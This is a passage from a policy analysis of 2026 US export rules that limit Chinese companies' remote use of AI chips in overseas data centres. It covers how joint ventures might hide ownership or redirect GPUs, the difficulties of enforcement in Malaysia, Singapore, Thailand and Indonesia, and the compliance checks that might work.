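and the venture needs a licence. These are shares of the computing power, and the partner's shareholding has no effect on the calculation. A partner with 1% of the shares and 800 GPUs would be over the limit, and one with 49% of the shares and no GPUs would use none of it.

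According to National Law Review, 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed the limit. (It rates the H100 at 15,832 TPP. At 15,824, it would take 759.) A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. In a data centre with 4,000 GPUs, a Chinese company reaches it with 19% of the capacity if they are H100s, but with less than 6% if they are B300s. A rack of 72 B300s has 3.9 million TPP, so three racks stay under the limit but a fourth would exceed it.

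TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do over a year. Suppose the Chinese partner used all 4,000 H100s for one month and none for the other eleven. It would average 333 GPUs over the year but have access to 63.3 million TPP during that month. The word "access" suggests that BIS would look at the peak. If so, a contract that lets the partner save up its GPU-hours for a large training run would need a licence even if its yearly allowance were modest.

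The limit probably applies to all Chinese customers of a data centre together. WilmerHale describes the calculation this way, and the rule refers to "companies" in the plural. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would then exceed the limit, although each has only about half the permitted amount. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, instead refers to computing power provided to "a" Chinese company and advises operators to track the total for each customer group. A cautious operator would count all the Chinese customers of a data centre together.

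BIS also adds up the capacity of *linked data centres*, separate sites that work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Batam and running them as one cloud. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

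This is harder to apply to a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. If the company trained one model across all the sites, they would arguably be linked, since they would be sharing a workload. If it ran a finished model separately at each site, they might not be linked, and the company could have 7,000 H100s without any provider needing a licence.

### Indirect users and later changes

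The limit also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through someone else. According to Katten, it applies when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to the company. In the earlier example, passing 1,000 GPUs to the Chinese partner through a Malaysian front customer would therefore not make the arrangement lawful.

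This matters particularly for joint ventures, because the venture can be the intermediary. If it used all 4,000 GPUs to train a model and then licensed the model to its Chinese shareholder, it would apparently be providing more than five times the permitted computing power for the shareholder's benefit, even though the shareholder never logged in to a server. The November rule also repealed the control on model weights, so US rules now focus on the computing power behind such a model. The phrase "providing models", read literally, could even cover a Malaysian lab that trains a model for its own market and later sells it in China. BIS will probably have to clarify how close the connection to the Chinese customer must be.

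A data centre can also come under the rule after buying its chips. If the example venture served only Malaysian customers for two years and then gave its Chinese partner 800 GPUs, BIS would treat the change as an in-country transfer, even though nobody had moved a server. The venture would need the licence, not the company that sold it the chips. The same would apply to a later owner that had no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship covered chips without a licence now have to warn their customers about this in writing.

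Much depends on what the supplier knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. It has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

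This makes confidentiality agreements like YTL's with its customers in Johor harder to keep. An operator can still withhold its customers' names from the public, but it may now have to give a server dealer information about them, which the dealer must be able to pass on to BIS.

BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for specified goods, even if the company hasn't discovered the Chinese use. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content doesn't apply, so putting the chips into a server made in Taiwan doesn't avoid the rule.

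### Existing rentals and recommendation systems

A data centre that was already providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted computing power has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Applying by the deadline isn't enough, but Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't explain what happens to a data centre that has applied and still has no licence by then.

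The legal basis of this deadline is also odd. The rest of section 744.24 requires a licence for an export, a reexport or a transfer. None of these obviously takes place when a data centre keeps serving an existing tenant, and WilmerHale points out that BIS did not say which prohibition the licence would lift. A data centre without American staff or property might ignore the deadline, but it would risk losing its supply of new chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, foreign companies involved in evasion could also be put on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports.

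If a licence were refused and the Chinese partner had to stop using the computing power after two years, the example venture would owe the partner the unused $72 million of its advance payment. New contracts will presumably specify who bears this risk, and Chinese customers may be less willing to pay so far in advance.

The rule exempts computing power that Chinese companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made.

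ByteDance would be an obvious candidate for the exemption, since it reportedly uses much of its data-centre capacity abroad for video and online shopping. But a cluster that recommended videos and also trained a chatbot, even at different times, would not qualify, and neither would a recommender with a model that can generate new text or images. The exemption is also uncertain, because BIS's introduction to the rule apparently contradicts the rule's text. Katten reports that the introduction allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for only 90 days without a licence. The text should normally prevail, but Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

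### The older 50% test

In the explanation accompanying the November rule, BIS said that another section of the regulations, 744.23, already requires a licence to export advanced chips on behalf of a Chinese company. WilmerHale quotes BIS's examples, in which the Chinese company either bought the chips itself or is a data centre's only or main remote user, with more than half of the "total compute".

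This test has no minimum size, so it can cover data centres that are too small to reach the new limit. If another venture has only 1,000 H100s and a Chinese company uses 60% of them, the company uses 9.5 million TPP, which is under the limit, but it is the main user.

| H100s in the data centre | Used by one Chinese company | TPP used | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 720 (18%) | 11.4 million | No | No |
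| 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 2,400 (60%) | 38.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 9.5 million | No | Yes |

The two tests are equally strict for a data centre with about 1,517 H100s, because half of those chips add up to the 12-million TPP limit. The 50% test is stricter for smaller data centres, and the new limit is stricter for bigger ones. For example, Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia would use slightly less than half of the site's initial power, but at 54,000 TPP each they would total about 27 times the new limit.

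BIS gives the 50% figure as an example of when a chip is for a Chinese company, so 49% may sometimes require a licence too, particularly if the company also financed the purchase. It's also unclear whether "total compute" means all the GPUs or only those in use. If the Chinese partner in the example venture used 1,600 GPUs, Malaysian customers used 1,400 and 1,000 stood idle, the partner would be using 40% of all the GPUs but 53% of those in use.

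The test also differs from the new limit in timing. It depends on whom the chips were exported for, so the plans at the time of shipment matter most. If the venture ordered its H100s in 2025 with a contract reserving 60% of them for its Chinese partner, BIS would probably argue that the shipment needed a licence from the start. If the venture expected Malaysian customers and the Chinese partner took over the capacity later, BIS would have a weaker case under the old rule, and the new limit would apply only to use after it came into force.

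BIS's interpretation could make some earlier rentals violations. If Alibaba was meant to be the main user of the data centre that received Megaspeed's chips, for example, importing them might have been unlawful even if they all stayed in Southeast Asia. Nobody has published Alibaba's share of the capacity, so this is only a possibility.

### Did the 2023 rule really cover rentals?

BIS can reasonably argue that its 2023 rule is consistent with its opinions of 2009 and 2014, because the opinions concerned the service of providing computing power and the rule concerned the shipment of chips. Renting out a server may not be an export, but sending a server to Malaysia so that a Chinese company can use nearly all of it is an export, and in ordinary language that server is "for" the Chinese company.

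The main argument against BIS is that it didn't say in its May 2025 policy statement that chips for a mainly Chinese data centre already needed a licence, which would have been natural if it had believed so. The statement instead treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for military uses. It covered projects of every size, so it doesn't strictly contradict the 50% test, but a careful reader would probably not have guessed that the test existed. The claim that the rule applied continuously is also harder to follow because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 to another section, as BIS (2026) recounts in its guidance of 31 May.

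Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable". Wiley goes further, writing that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access. BIS's interpretation seems possible but far from obvious, and it would be hard to justify punishing companies that followed the common understanding.

BIS nevertheless encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. An operator whose main tenant is Chinese has to apply for a licence by February to continue the rental lawfully, but by applying it would tell BIS about an arrangement that, in BIS's view, may have been illegal for years. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before making any disclosure.

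BIS's power to issue the new rule is also in some doubt. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled goods. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to what many saw as a gap in the agency's authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. A company challenging the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that the agency did not already have this power.

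BIS could reply that it regulates the chips and not the service, and that the regulations have long treated a change of use as a transfer. That reply is fairly convincing for new shipments and for data centres that take on Chinese customers later. It is less convincing for the 90-day deadline, where neither the chips nor their use has changed.

### Licences for five more countries

The November rule has a separate licence requirement for chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement also covers local resales, so the example venture would need a licence even to buy used servers from another Malaysian company.

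BIS will consider the effect on US security, the quality of each country's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). The exemption for buyers with an American headquarters or parent doesn't cover the limit on Chinese use. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore import chips without a licence if its supplier files the monthly reports, but it needs one to rent 800 H100s to ByteDance.

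The licensing rules favour renting over owning. BIS reviews applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, but it normally refuses to let Chinese-headquartered companies buy powerful chips directly. A Chinese firm that wants computing power in Malaysia would therefore probably do better as a declared customer than as the majority owner of a venture. The difference might be small in practice, since BIS hasn't explained what it will look for in its case-by-case reviews.

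### Early effects

Companies reacted before BIS had time to decide many applications. Moonshot, for example, gave up its lease in Indonesia. Its provider could presumably have applied for a licence, which suggests that the uncertainty alone was enough to end the deal. But Moonshot may also have had commercial reasons, and one cancelled lease is weak evidence of the rule's wider effect.

Some suppliers have become stricter than the rule requires. The example venture could lawfully let its partner use 720 H100s, but Nvidia's distributors might then refuse to sell it replacements, as they have reportedly threatened to do. This policy is sensible for a distributor, because losing one customer costs much less than a BIS investigation.

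Earlier in November, before the new rule, Nvidia told data centres that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator of the example venture that relied on this minimum could let Chinese customers use up to 1,960 GPUs, or about 31 million TPP, more than two and a half times the new limit. Nvidia's instruction is much closer to the older 50% test than to the new rule.

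### The case for and against restricting remote use

The security argument is that a Chinese lab gets almost the same benefit from a chip in Johor as from one in Shanghai. It can train a model remotely and copy the result home, and the Chinese military could use that model as easily as one trained on imported chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule describes the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls". The argument is persuasive for anyone who accepts the restrictions on sales. Remote access was also substantial, providing about a quarter of China's AI computing power by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

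But renting, unlike buying, lets the chips' owner cut off the user. The United States can stop a training run before it finishes by putting pressure on a data centre in Norway or Malaysia, but it can't do this with smuggled servers in China. If the rule drives Chinese companies from open rentals to smugglers or secret middlemen, the US may lose both this power and its knowledge of who uses the chips. How many would switch is unknown. Smuggling tens of thousands of chips is presumably harder than renting them, so the rule would probably still reduce the total computing power Chinese companies get.

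Nvidia has defended foreign clouds that serve Chinese customers. The commercial argument is that an American company makes the sales, the chips stay outside China, and Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has an interest in selling the chips, but the argument has some force for ordinary uses such as online shopping, where a ban would do little for security. The exemption for recommender systems partly reflects this point.

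The rule threatens the host countries' computing industry, which grew partly on Chinese demand. Southeast Asia already has more computing capacity than it can use, and local operators now have to apply for licences that their American competitors in the same country don't need. Commerce may also impose import restrictions if it thinks a country tolerates evasion. The United Arab Emirates gets better treatment, because BIS presumes that it will approve most applications for chips going there. Malaysia could reasonably ask why it doesn't get the same treatment, though BIS could point to the smuggling cases that went through the country. No good public estimate exists of what the rule will cost these countries.

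Chinese chip makers such as Huawei could gain customers, and every lab that adapts its software to Chinese hardware has less reason to return to Nvidia. But the Chinese government was already promoting the switch to Chinese hardware before the rule, so only part of any gain would be due to the loss of rentals.

The US government has also tried to limit what Chinese chip makers can do with the extra demand. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. That warning would discourage a data centre in Malaysia from replacing its Nvidia servers with Huawei ones. So Huawei's gains would come mainly inside China and depend on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

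## Why are hidden control and redirection hard to detect and prove?

To prove that a joint venture secretly gave its Chinese partner computing power, an investigator has to establish who owns the venture, who controls it, where its chips are, who uses them, and which of the people involved knew. Different people hold the answers, usually in several countries. An investigator who was 80% sure of each of the five would, if they were independent, have only a

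0.80⁵ = 33%

chance of being right about all of them. The real chance would be higher, because findings often support each other, but strong suspicion at every step can still fall well short of proof.

Not every case needs all five. If a supplier sent H100s without a licence to a venture with a Chinese ultimate parent, proof of the parent's identity and the shipment could be enough. BIS needs even less proof to put a company on the Entity List, as when it listed Megaspeed over a "significant risk". Redirection is harder to prove because the ownership and the shipments can both be lawful, so the case depends on who used the chips and who knew about it.

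### Who owns the company?

Hidden control is hard to detect when only the owners and the agents who set up their holding companies know the full chain of ownership. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that Chinese technology firms often use several layers of companies in places with limited transparency, such as the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. Mergers and reorganisations keep changing these layers, and regulators in Southeast Asia often lack current information about them. In the example venture, an offshore company with a Chinese owner could own the Malaysian firm that holds 80% of the shares, and the venture's share register would not show it.

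Finding that a company has a Chinese parent may not prove a violation. In November 2026, CBS News reported that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to at least two California companies with Chinese owners, RiCloud AI and Aivres.

RiCloud, a data-centre company in San Jose, had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It later became a "preferred" partner, which gives it priority access to advanced chips. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to Republic World's *Nvidia’s Chips Reaching China?*, which summarises the investigation. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* notes that Nvidia nevertheless counts its sales to RiCloud as American sales in its filings. Nvidia didn't answer CBS's questions about its background checks. The US government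 has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

RiCloud's best-known customer is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that earned $609,000 in 2025. In 2026, it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia B300s for $120 million. Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, had become Agencia's chairman too. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission called the agreement a non-binding letter of intent, according to UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny*. Agencia had paid a deposit, but the letter did not guarantee it any servers. At eight GPUs per server, the deal would cover 2,400 B300s, more than ten times the number that needs a licence when a data centre abroad provides them to Chinese companies. An investigator would still need to find out where the servers were going and who would use them.

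Aivres, the server maker that supplied Indosat's data centre in Jakarta, is a much bigger business. It was called Inspur Systems until 2023. In March of that year, BIS put the Chinese Inspur group on the Entity List. The Californian company kept the same offices and staff when it changed its name, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. Aivres itself is not on the list, and Nvidia ranks it as an "elite" partner.

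Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion in computers with Blackwell chips. The buyers included Megaspeed and Aolani, which rent computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance. International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* points out that these trade records do not establish that anyone illegally transferred chips to China. Asia Times reports that an Nvidia spokesman said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help ensure compliance. Aivres did not respond to CBS.

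It is still unclear who owns Aivres. In August 2023 Inspur's Shenzhen-listed unit, now called IEIT Systems, described Aivres as a wholly owned subsidiary, but the unit's next annual report no longer mentioned it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur owned 33% of Aivres, while court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems. Some Chinese commentators claim that a state-owned company, China Greatwall, now controls Aivres, but they cite no official source.

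The 33% figure and the court filings may be compatible. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, the one-third stake is in Aivres's parent. If that parent is IEIT Systems, Aivres can be its subsidiary even though the Inspur group owns only a third of IEIT. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not apply at 33%, and it excludes companies in the United States anyway. Nvidia's sales to a company in California are also not exports. Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester have asked the Commerce Department to tighten the rules for such subsidiaries, which suggests they consider the present rules too weak.

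### Who controls it, and where are the chips?

Control depends on the shareholders' agreement, the loans and the management contract. The partners, their lawyers and their lenders hold these documents, and an American agency can't simply order a Malaysian company to hand them over. Employees could say who really gives the orders, but may not want to. Singapore's police concluded that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The police had impounded her passport and could question her in person, which BIS can rarely do abroad.

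To locate the chips, an investigator has to trace each server's movements from the factory. That information is split among the supplier, which knows where it sent the server; customs officials, who know the declared destination; and the data centre, which knows what is in its racks. Sales figures are little help because customers often pay through an office in another country. Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, but products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*.

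Customs records have gaps as well. Malaysia has required a permit to export powerful American AI chips since July 2025, but it doesn't require one to import them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. It therefore has no import permits to compare with its export permits. In November 2026 the trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left.

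Even inspectors who count the servers in person can be deceived. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder and two other men fabricated documents and used fake equipment to pass inventory audits, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

An investigator who relied on press reports could mistake a lawful rental for smuggling. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech rents are in Jakarta, where Indosat had installed them by October 2025. Yet PC Gamer describes these chips, supplied in Aivres servers, as having reached China through Southeast Asia, and Asia Times describes Aivres's Blackwell servers the same way.

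### Who used the chips, and who knew?

The best evidence of who used the GPUs is in the scheduler's logs and customer accounts, which the operator holds. In a joint venture, the operator may be the Chinese partner itself. Power readings and network traffic can reveal unexpected activity but rarely identify the user.

Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Finding a Chinese customer in Johor therefore gives an investigator little reason for suspicion. The investigator would have to show that the customer was using more capacity than the venture had declared or the rules allowed.

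Proving knowledge usually takes messages, meeting records or testimony. A supplier can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs, but someone still has to show that it saw them. For example, Singapore police opened an inquiry in February 2025 and decided a year later that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over possibly inaccurate declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They gave her a stern warning over inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. Six other people remain under investigation, but none has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

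US authorities also generally have only five years to bring an export-control case, though BIS's head of enforcement has asked Congress for ten, as Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports. If an arrangement stayed hidden for three years, investigators would have only two left to work through all these steps.

### BIS's investigators

BIS has few people for this work. In Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of the agency told Congress that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for far more:

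| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Other counts of staff abroad are lower, probably because they include fewer kinds of job. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) reports 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, with none assigned to dozens of countries, and more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year. If 11 officers did all of these checks, each would have done about 127, or roughly one every two working days. That may be enough time to see whether servers are in the right building, but hardly enough to work out who has been using them.

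The Atlantic reported that Commerce had assigned some BIS agents to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's personal security detail, usually three or four at a time, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, so four would be only about 2% of them. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a chip case.

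CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* contains a more serious allegation. Former officials said that enforcement officers had reported suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that the department's leaders did nothing. They also said up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. These claims call for caution because the officials are anonymous and the department did not respond. But if they are right, hiring more agents would solve only part of the problem. Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of the agency's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

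Kessler testified that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which gives a more favourable picture. But the largest recent settlement, $252 million, was with Applied Materials, an American company whose records BIS could obtain much more easily than those of a venture in Johor.

The maximum fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction, or about $374,000 if that is higher. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, calls this too low to deter offenders. Suppose a company makes a profit of 30% on an illegal deal. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of paying it is greater than

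0.30 ÷ 2 = 15%.

This leaves out prison sentences and the loss of future supplies, which may deter a company more than the fine. But if hidden arrangements are rarely discovered, even a fairly large fine may be worth risking.

### Help from host governments

BIS depends on other governments for access to buildings, witnesses and company records. These governments enforce their own laws, which may allow what US rules forbid. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but its police can investigate a false declaration about where servers are going. If the example venture told Malaysian customs the truth and then gave its partner too many GPU-hours, it might break US rules without committing any obvious offence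 in Malaysia.

Singapore has the strongest enforcement system of the four Southeast Asian governments, but it complains about the help it gets from Washington. Its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025. They did not learn that the United States was interested in Megaspeed until 24 June, when BIS came to inspect the company. The American investigation had begun in 2024, so the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months.

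From September 2025, Singapore repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for information about Supermicro. It says it received little, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that "not all of it was forthcoming". Washington may have wanted to protect its own criminal investigation. Singapore also accuses Supermicro of limited cooperation. Supermicro says that it has answered all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

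Wong has offered to facilitate American checks on chips in Singapore, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips*, and the two governments are working on a mechanism for the US to do its own enforcement. This would help less with servers that pass through Singapore than with chips that stay there, since Wong says Singapore lacks full information on where those servers end up.

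Malaysia has more to lose from strict enforcement. Data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the total. On 10 November the trade minister said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. The shift came as bankers reported that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. Malaysia wants Chinese customers but needs American chips to serve them, so US pressure can make it more willing to investigate.

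The Thai government may be too close to a suspected company to investigate it impartially. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that US officials suspect a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers to China. If the suspicion is correct, Thai investigators would have to pursue a company that the government relies on for its AI plans.

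Less is known about enforcement in Indonesia. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta appeared lawful, so the authorities had no obvious reason to investigate it. Indonesia's sovereign fund also owns a stake in DayOne, which gives the state a financial interest in the industry.

All four countries may have lost access to new servers for now. According to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026), the Financial Times and other outlets reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping to buyers there, but Singapore could not confirm this. Analysts at the rating agency Fitch expect these governments to find it harder to keep American technology while attracting Chinese investment. Fulcrum thinks the main constraint is expertise and resources rather than political will. That is probably true of tracing owners through offshore companies, but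 the Malaysian minister's remarks suggest that a government can also choose not to investigate thoroughly.

### What a joint venture adds

A joint venture can run a real business and still redirect part of its computing power. The example venture has an office, employees and Malaysian customers, so its site would look genuine to a visiting reporter, unlike the registered address of Megaspeed's owner.

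A joint venture's mix of customers also makes its records harder to interpret. If all 4,000 of its GPUs served one Chinese company, an investigator would need to identify only one user. If a front customer has 1,000 GPUs and genuine Malaysian customers have 1,800, the investigator has to check who is behind every account, and the genuine customers may reasonably object to disclosing their business to a foreign government.

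Responsibility is divided too. The Malaysian firm might order the servers and sign the supplier's forms, while the Chinese partner runs the machines and a landlord owns the building. Someone may therefore have signed a false statement without knowing it was false, and whoever did know may never have spoken to the supplier. An investigator would need to connect these two people, probably through messages between companies in different countries.

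If the Malaysian owner doesn't know about the secret arrangement, it can supply documents but can't testify about it. If it does know, it may be getting a share of the money and have good reason to keep quiet. The investigator can't easily tell whether the owner knows before making contact, and asking questions could give the Chinese partner time to change the logs.

### Partners, lenders and auditors as witnesses

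A second owner can also make the secret harder to keep. A single owner can settle most things privately, but two partners need a shareholders' agreement, budgets and a way of dividing the profit. Their interests also conflict. If the Chinese partner in the example secretly took 1,000 GPUs, the Malaysian owner's 80% share of the lost revenue would be $11.2 million a year, and a lawsuit over it could expose the logs.

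Other businesses also create records when they raise money, because lenders and shareholders want to know what they are funding. Agencia's letter of intent became public because the company had listed its shares on Nasdaq. The loan agreement that revealed ByteDance's use of Nscale's Norwegian data centre came out in much the same way, and borrowers in Shanghai described their restricted servers in loan documents.

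Sometimes a business reports a customer to the authorities. The server maker 2CRSi told shareholders in November 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a customer it had reported. It did not name the customer. CBS found records linking it to Greg Lui, a Californian businessman whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui has pleaded not guilty, and nobody has accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing. A tip-off also started the case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

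Reporting a customer or partner can be expensive. 2CRSi's American revenue fell from $201 million to $4.7 million in 2026, though the reports don't establish why. A Malaysian banker told The Straits Times that "no lender will touch you" once the US launches an investigation. A Malaysian owner that discovered redirection might therefore prefer to demand compensation from its partner without telling anyone else.

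Auditors are less likely to notice anything, because they examine the accounts rather than the GPUs. The 2,800 GPUs that the example venture declares as rented would bring in $39.2 million a year at $14,000 each. Secretly using another 1,000 would add about $530,000 to the electricity bill, little more than 1% of that revenue, and an auditor could easily attribute it to inefficient cooling. A lender that required regular reports on how the GPUs were used, as Macquarie did with Nscale, would be much more likely to notice.

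## What checks would work on a joint venture?

The most useful check on the example venture would be to give the server passwords to a company with no ties to either owner. The Chinese partner could then no longer use idle GPUs without permission or change the logs. But this would not expose a secret owner or a customer acting as a front. Neither would tracking each chip's location, which is the check Washington is closest to making compulsory.

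The table shows how well each check would work if someone in the venture were trying to hide the problem.

| Check | Hidden ownership | Control by contract | Redirection | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of owners and financing | Sometimes, by tracing the money | Yes, if it covers all contracts | No | No |
| Customer identity checks | No | No | Sometimes, if a customer is a front | No |
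| Audit, suspension and termination rights | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the logs are genuine | Yes |
| Independent administration of the servers | No | No, but it weakens the partner's control | Yes for idle GPUs, no for a front | Usually, because servers go offline |
| Usage reporting | No | Partly | Sometimes | Usually |
| Physical inspection | No | No | No | Yes, if inspectors test the chips |
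| Chip location checks | No | No | No | Yes |

### Owners, lenders and customers

Before selling any GPUs, a supplier could ask to see the venture's shareholders' agreement, capacity contracts, and records of loans and advance payments. In the example venture, the share register shows only the 80:20 split, but these documents would show that the Chinese partner had supplied 80% of the money and reserved 60% of the GPU-hours. Companies already have to scrutinise customers with "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by Chinese persons, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A question about ownership might miss a lender that holds no shares, so it helps to ask about financing separately.

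Hidden ownership is harder to find, and the best clue is probably where the money came from. If the Chinese partner had secretly lent the Malaysian firm its $32 million, the firm's older accounts might show that it could not have paid that sum itself. Checking the source of funds would also have been useful with Megaspeed, whose purchases far exceeded its own cash. A supplier that insisted on knowing who was paying would either have learned about Apex or been refused an answer, and a refusal would also have been informative.

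A dishonest venture can lie in its answers. But investigators can compare a signed statement with the real loan or contract and prove fairly easily that it is false, without first finding out who used the GPUs.

Customer identity checks put the same questions to the people who rent the GPUs. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the final recipient of chips sold to China must similarly screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such checks as feasible in the near term. They are technically simple for a single provider, but a customer it turns away can split its work among several others.

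The bigger problem with a joint venture is that the data centre can't always be trusted to do the checking. The Malaysian data centre that asked its Chinese tenant to work through a local company knew exactly who the tenant was. An outside checker would need to look beyond the registration papers, at the customer's staff, its revenue and the bank account that pays its bills. Renting 1,000 GPUs costs about $14 million a year at the Oracle price, and a new company with three directors and no other business would have trouble explaining where it got that much. These checks would be less likely to catch a well-established Malaysian firm that quietly resold its GPU-hours, because it could easily explain where the money came from.

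### Independent administrators and the right to stop

An independent administrator would run the scheduler, the customer accounts and the remote controls on each server, and keep a copy of the logs that neither owner could change. Engineers from the Chinese partner would submit their jobs as ordinary customers. This would prevent the partner from using the 1,000 "unsold" GPUs in the example. It would not prevent the partner from using GPUs through a front, because the administrator would be serving an apparently genuine Malaysian account.

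The cost seems bearable. If the venture needed ten outside engineers at $150,000 a year each, they would cost $1.5 million, or about 4% of the $39.2 million that its declared customers pay. The partner might reasonably object that outsiders could learn its trade secrets, or that its own engineers know the machines better. It could still advise on repairs if someone else supervised the work and access to one server did not give access to the others.

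Audit rights are of little use if nobody can act on what an audit finds. The Malaysian owner might discover redirection after two years and still do nothing, because ending the contract would mean refunding $72 million. The contract could remove much of this pressure by letting the venture keep some of the unused advance payment, or repay it slowly, if the partner breaks the rules. It could also let the administrator freeze a suspicious account during an audit without cutting off other users. A Chinese partner would probably want a lower price for accepting these terms, and refusing them at any price would be a warning sign.

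### Usage reports

A monthly report could list each customer's GPU-hours and any idle or broken machines. Providers already collect most of this data for billing, and Ansari classes their records as usable now. But a provider's records cover only that provider and depend on its honesty. An auditor could check the reported idle hours against an independent electricity meter.

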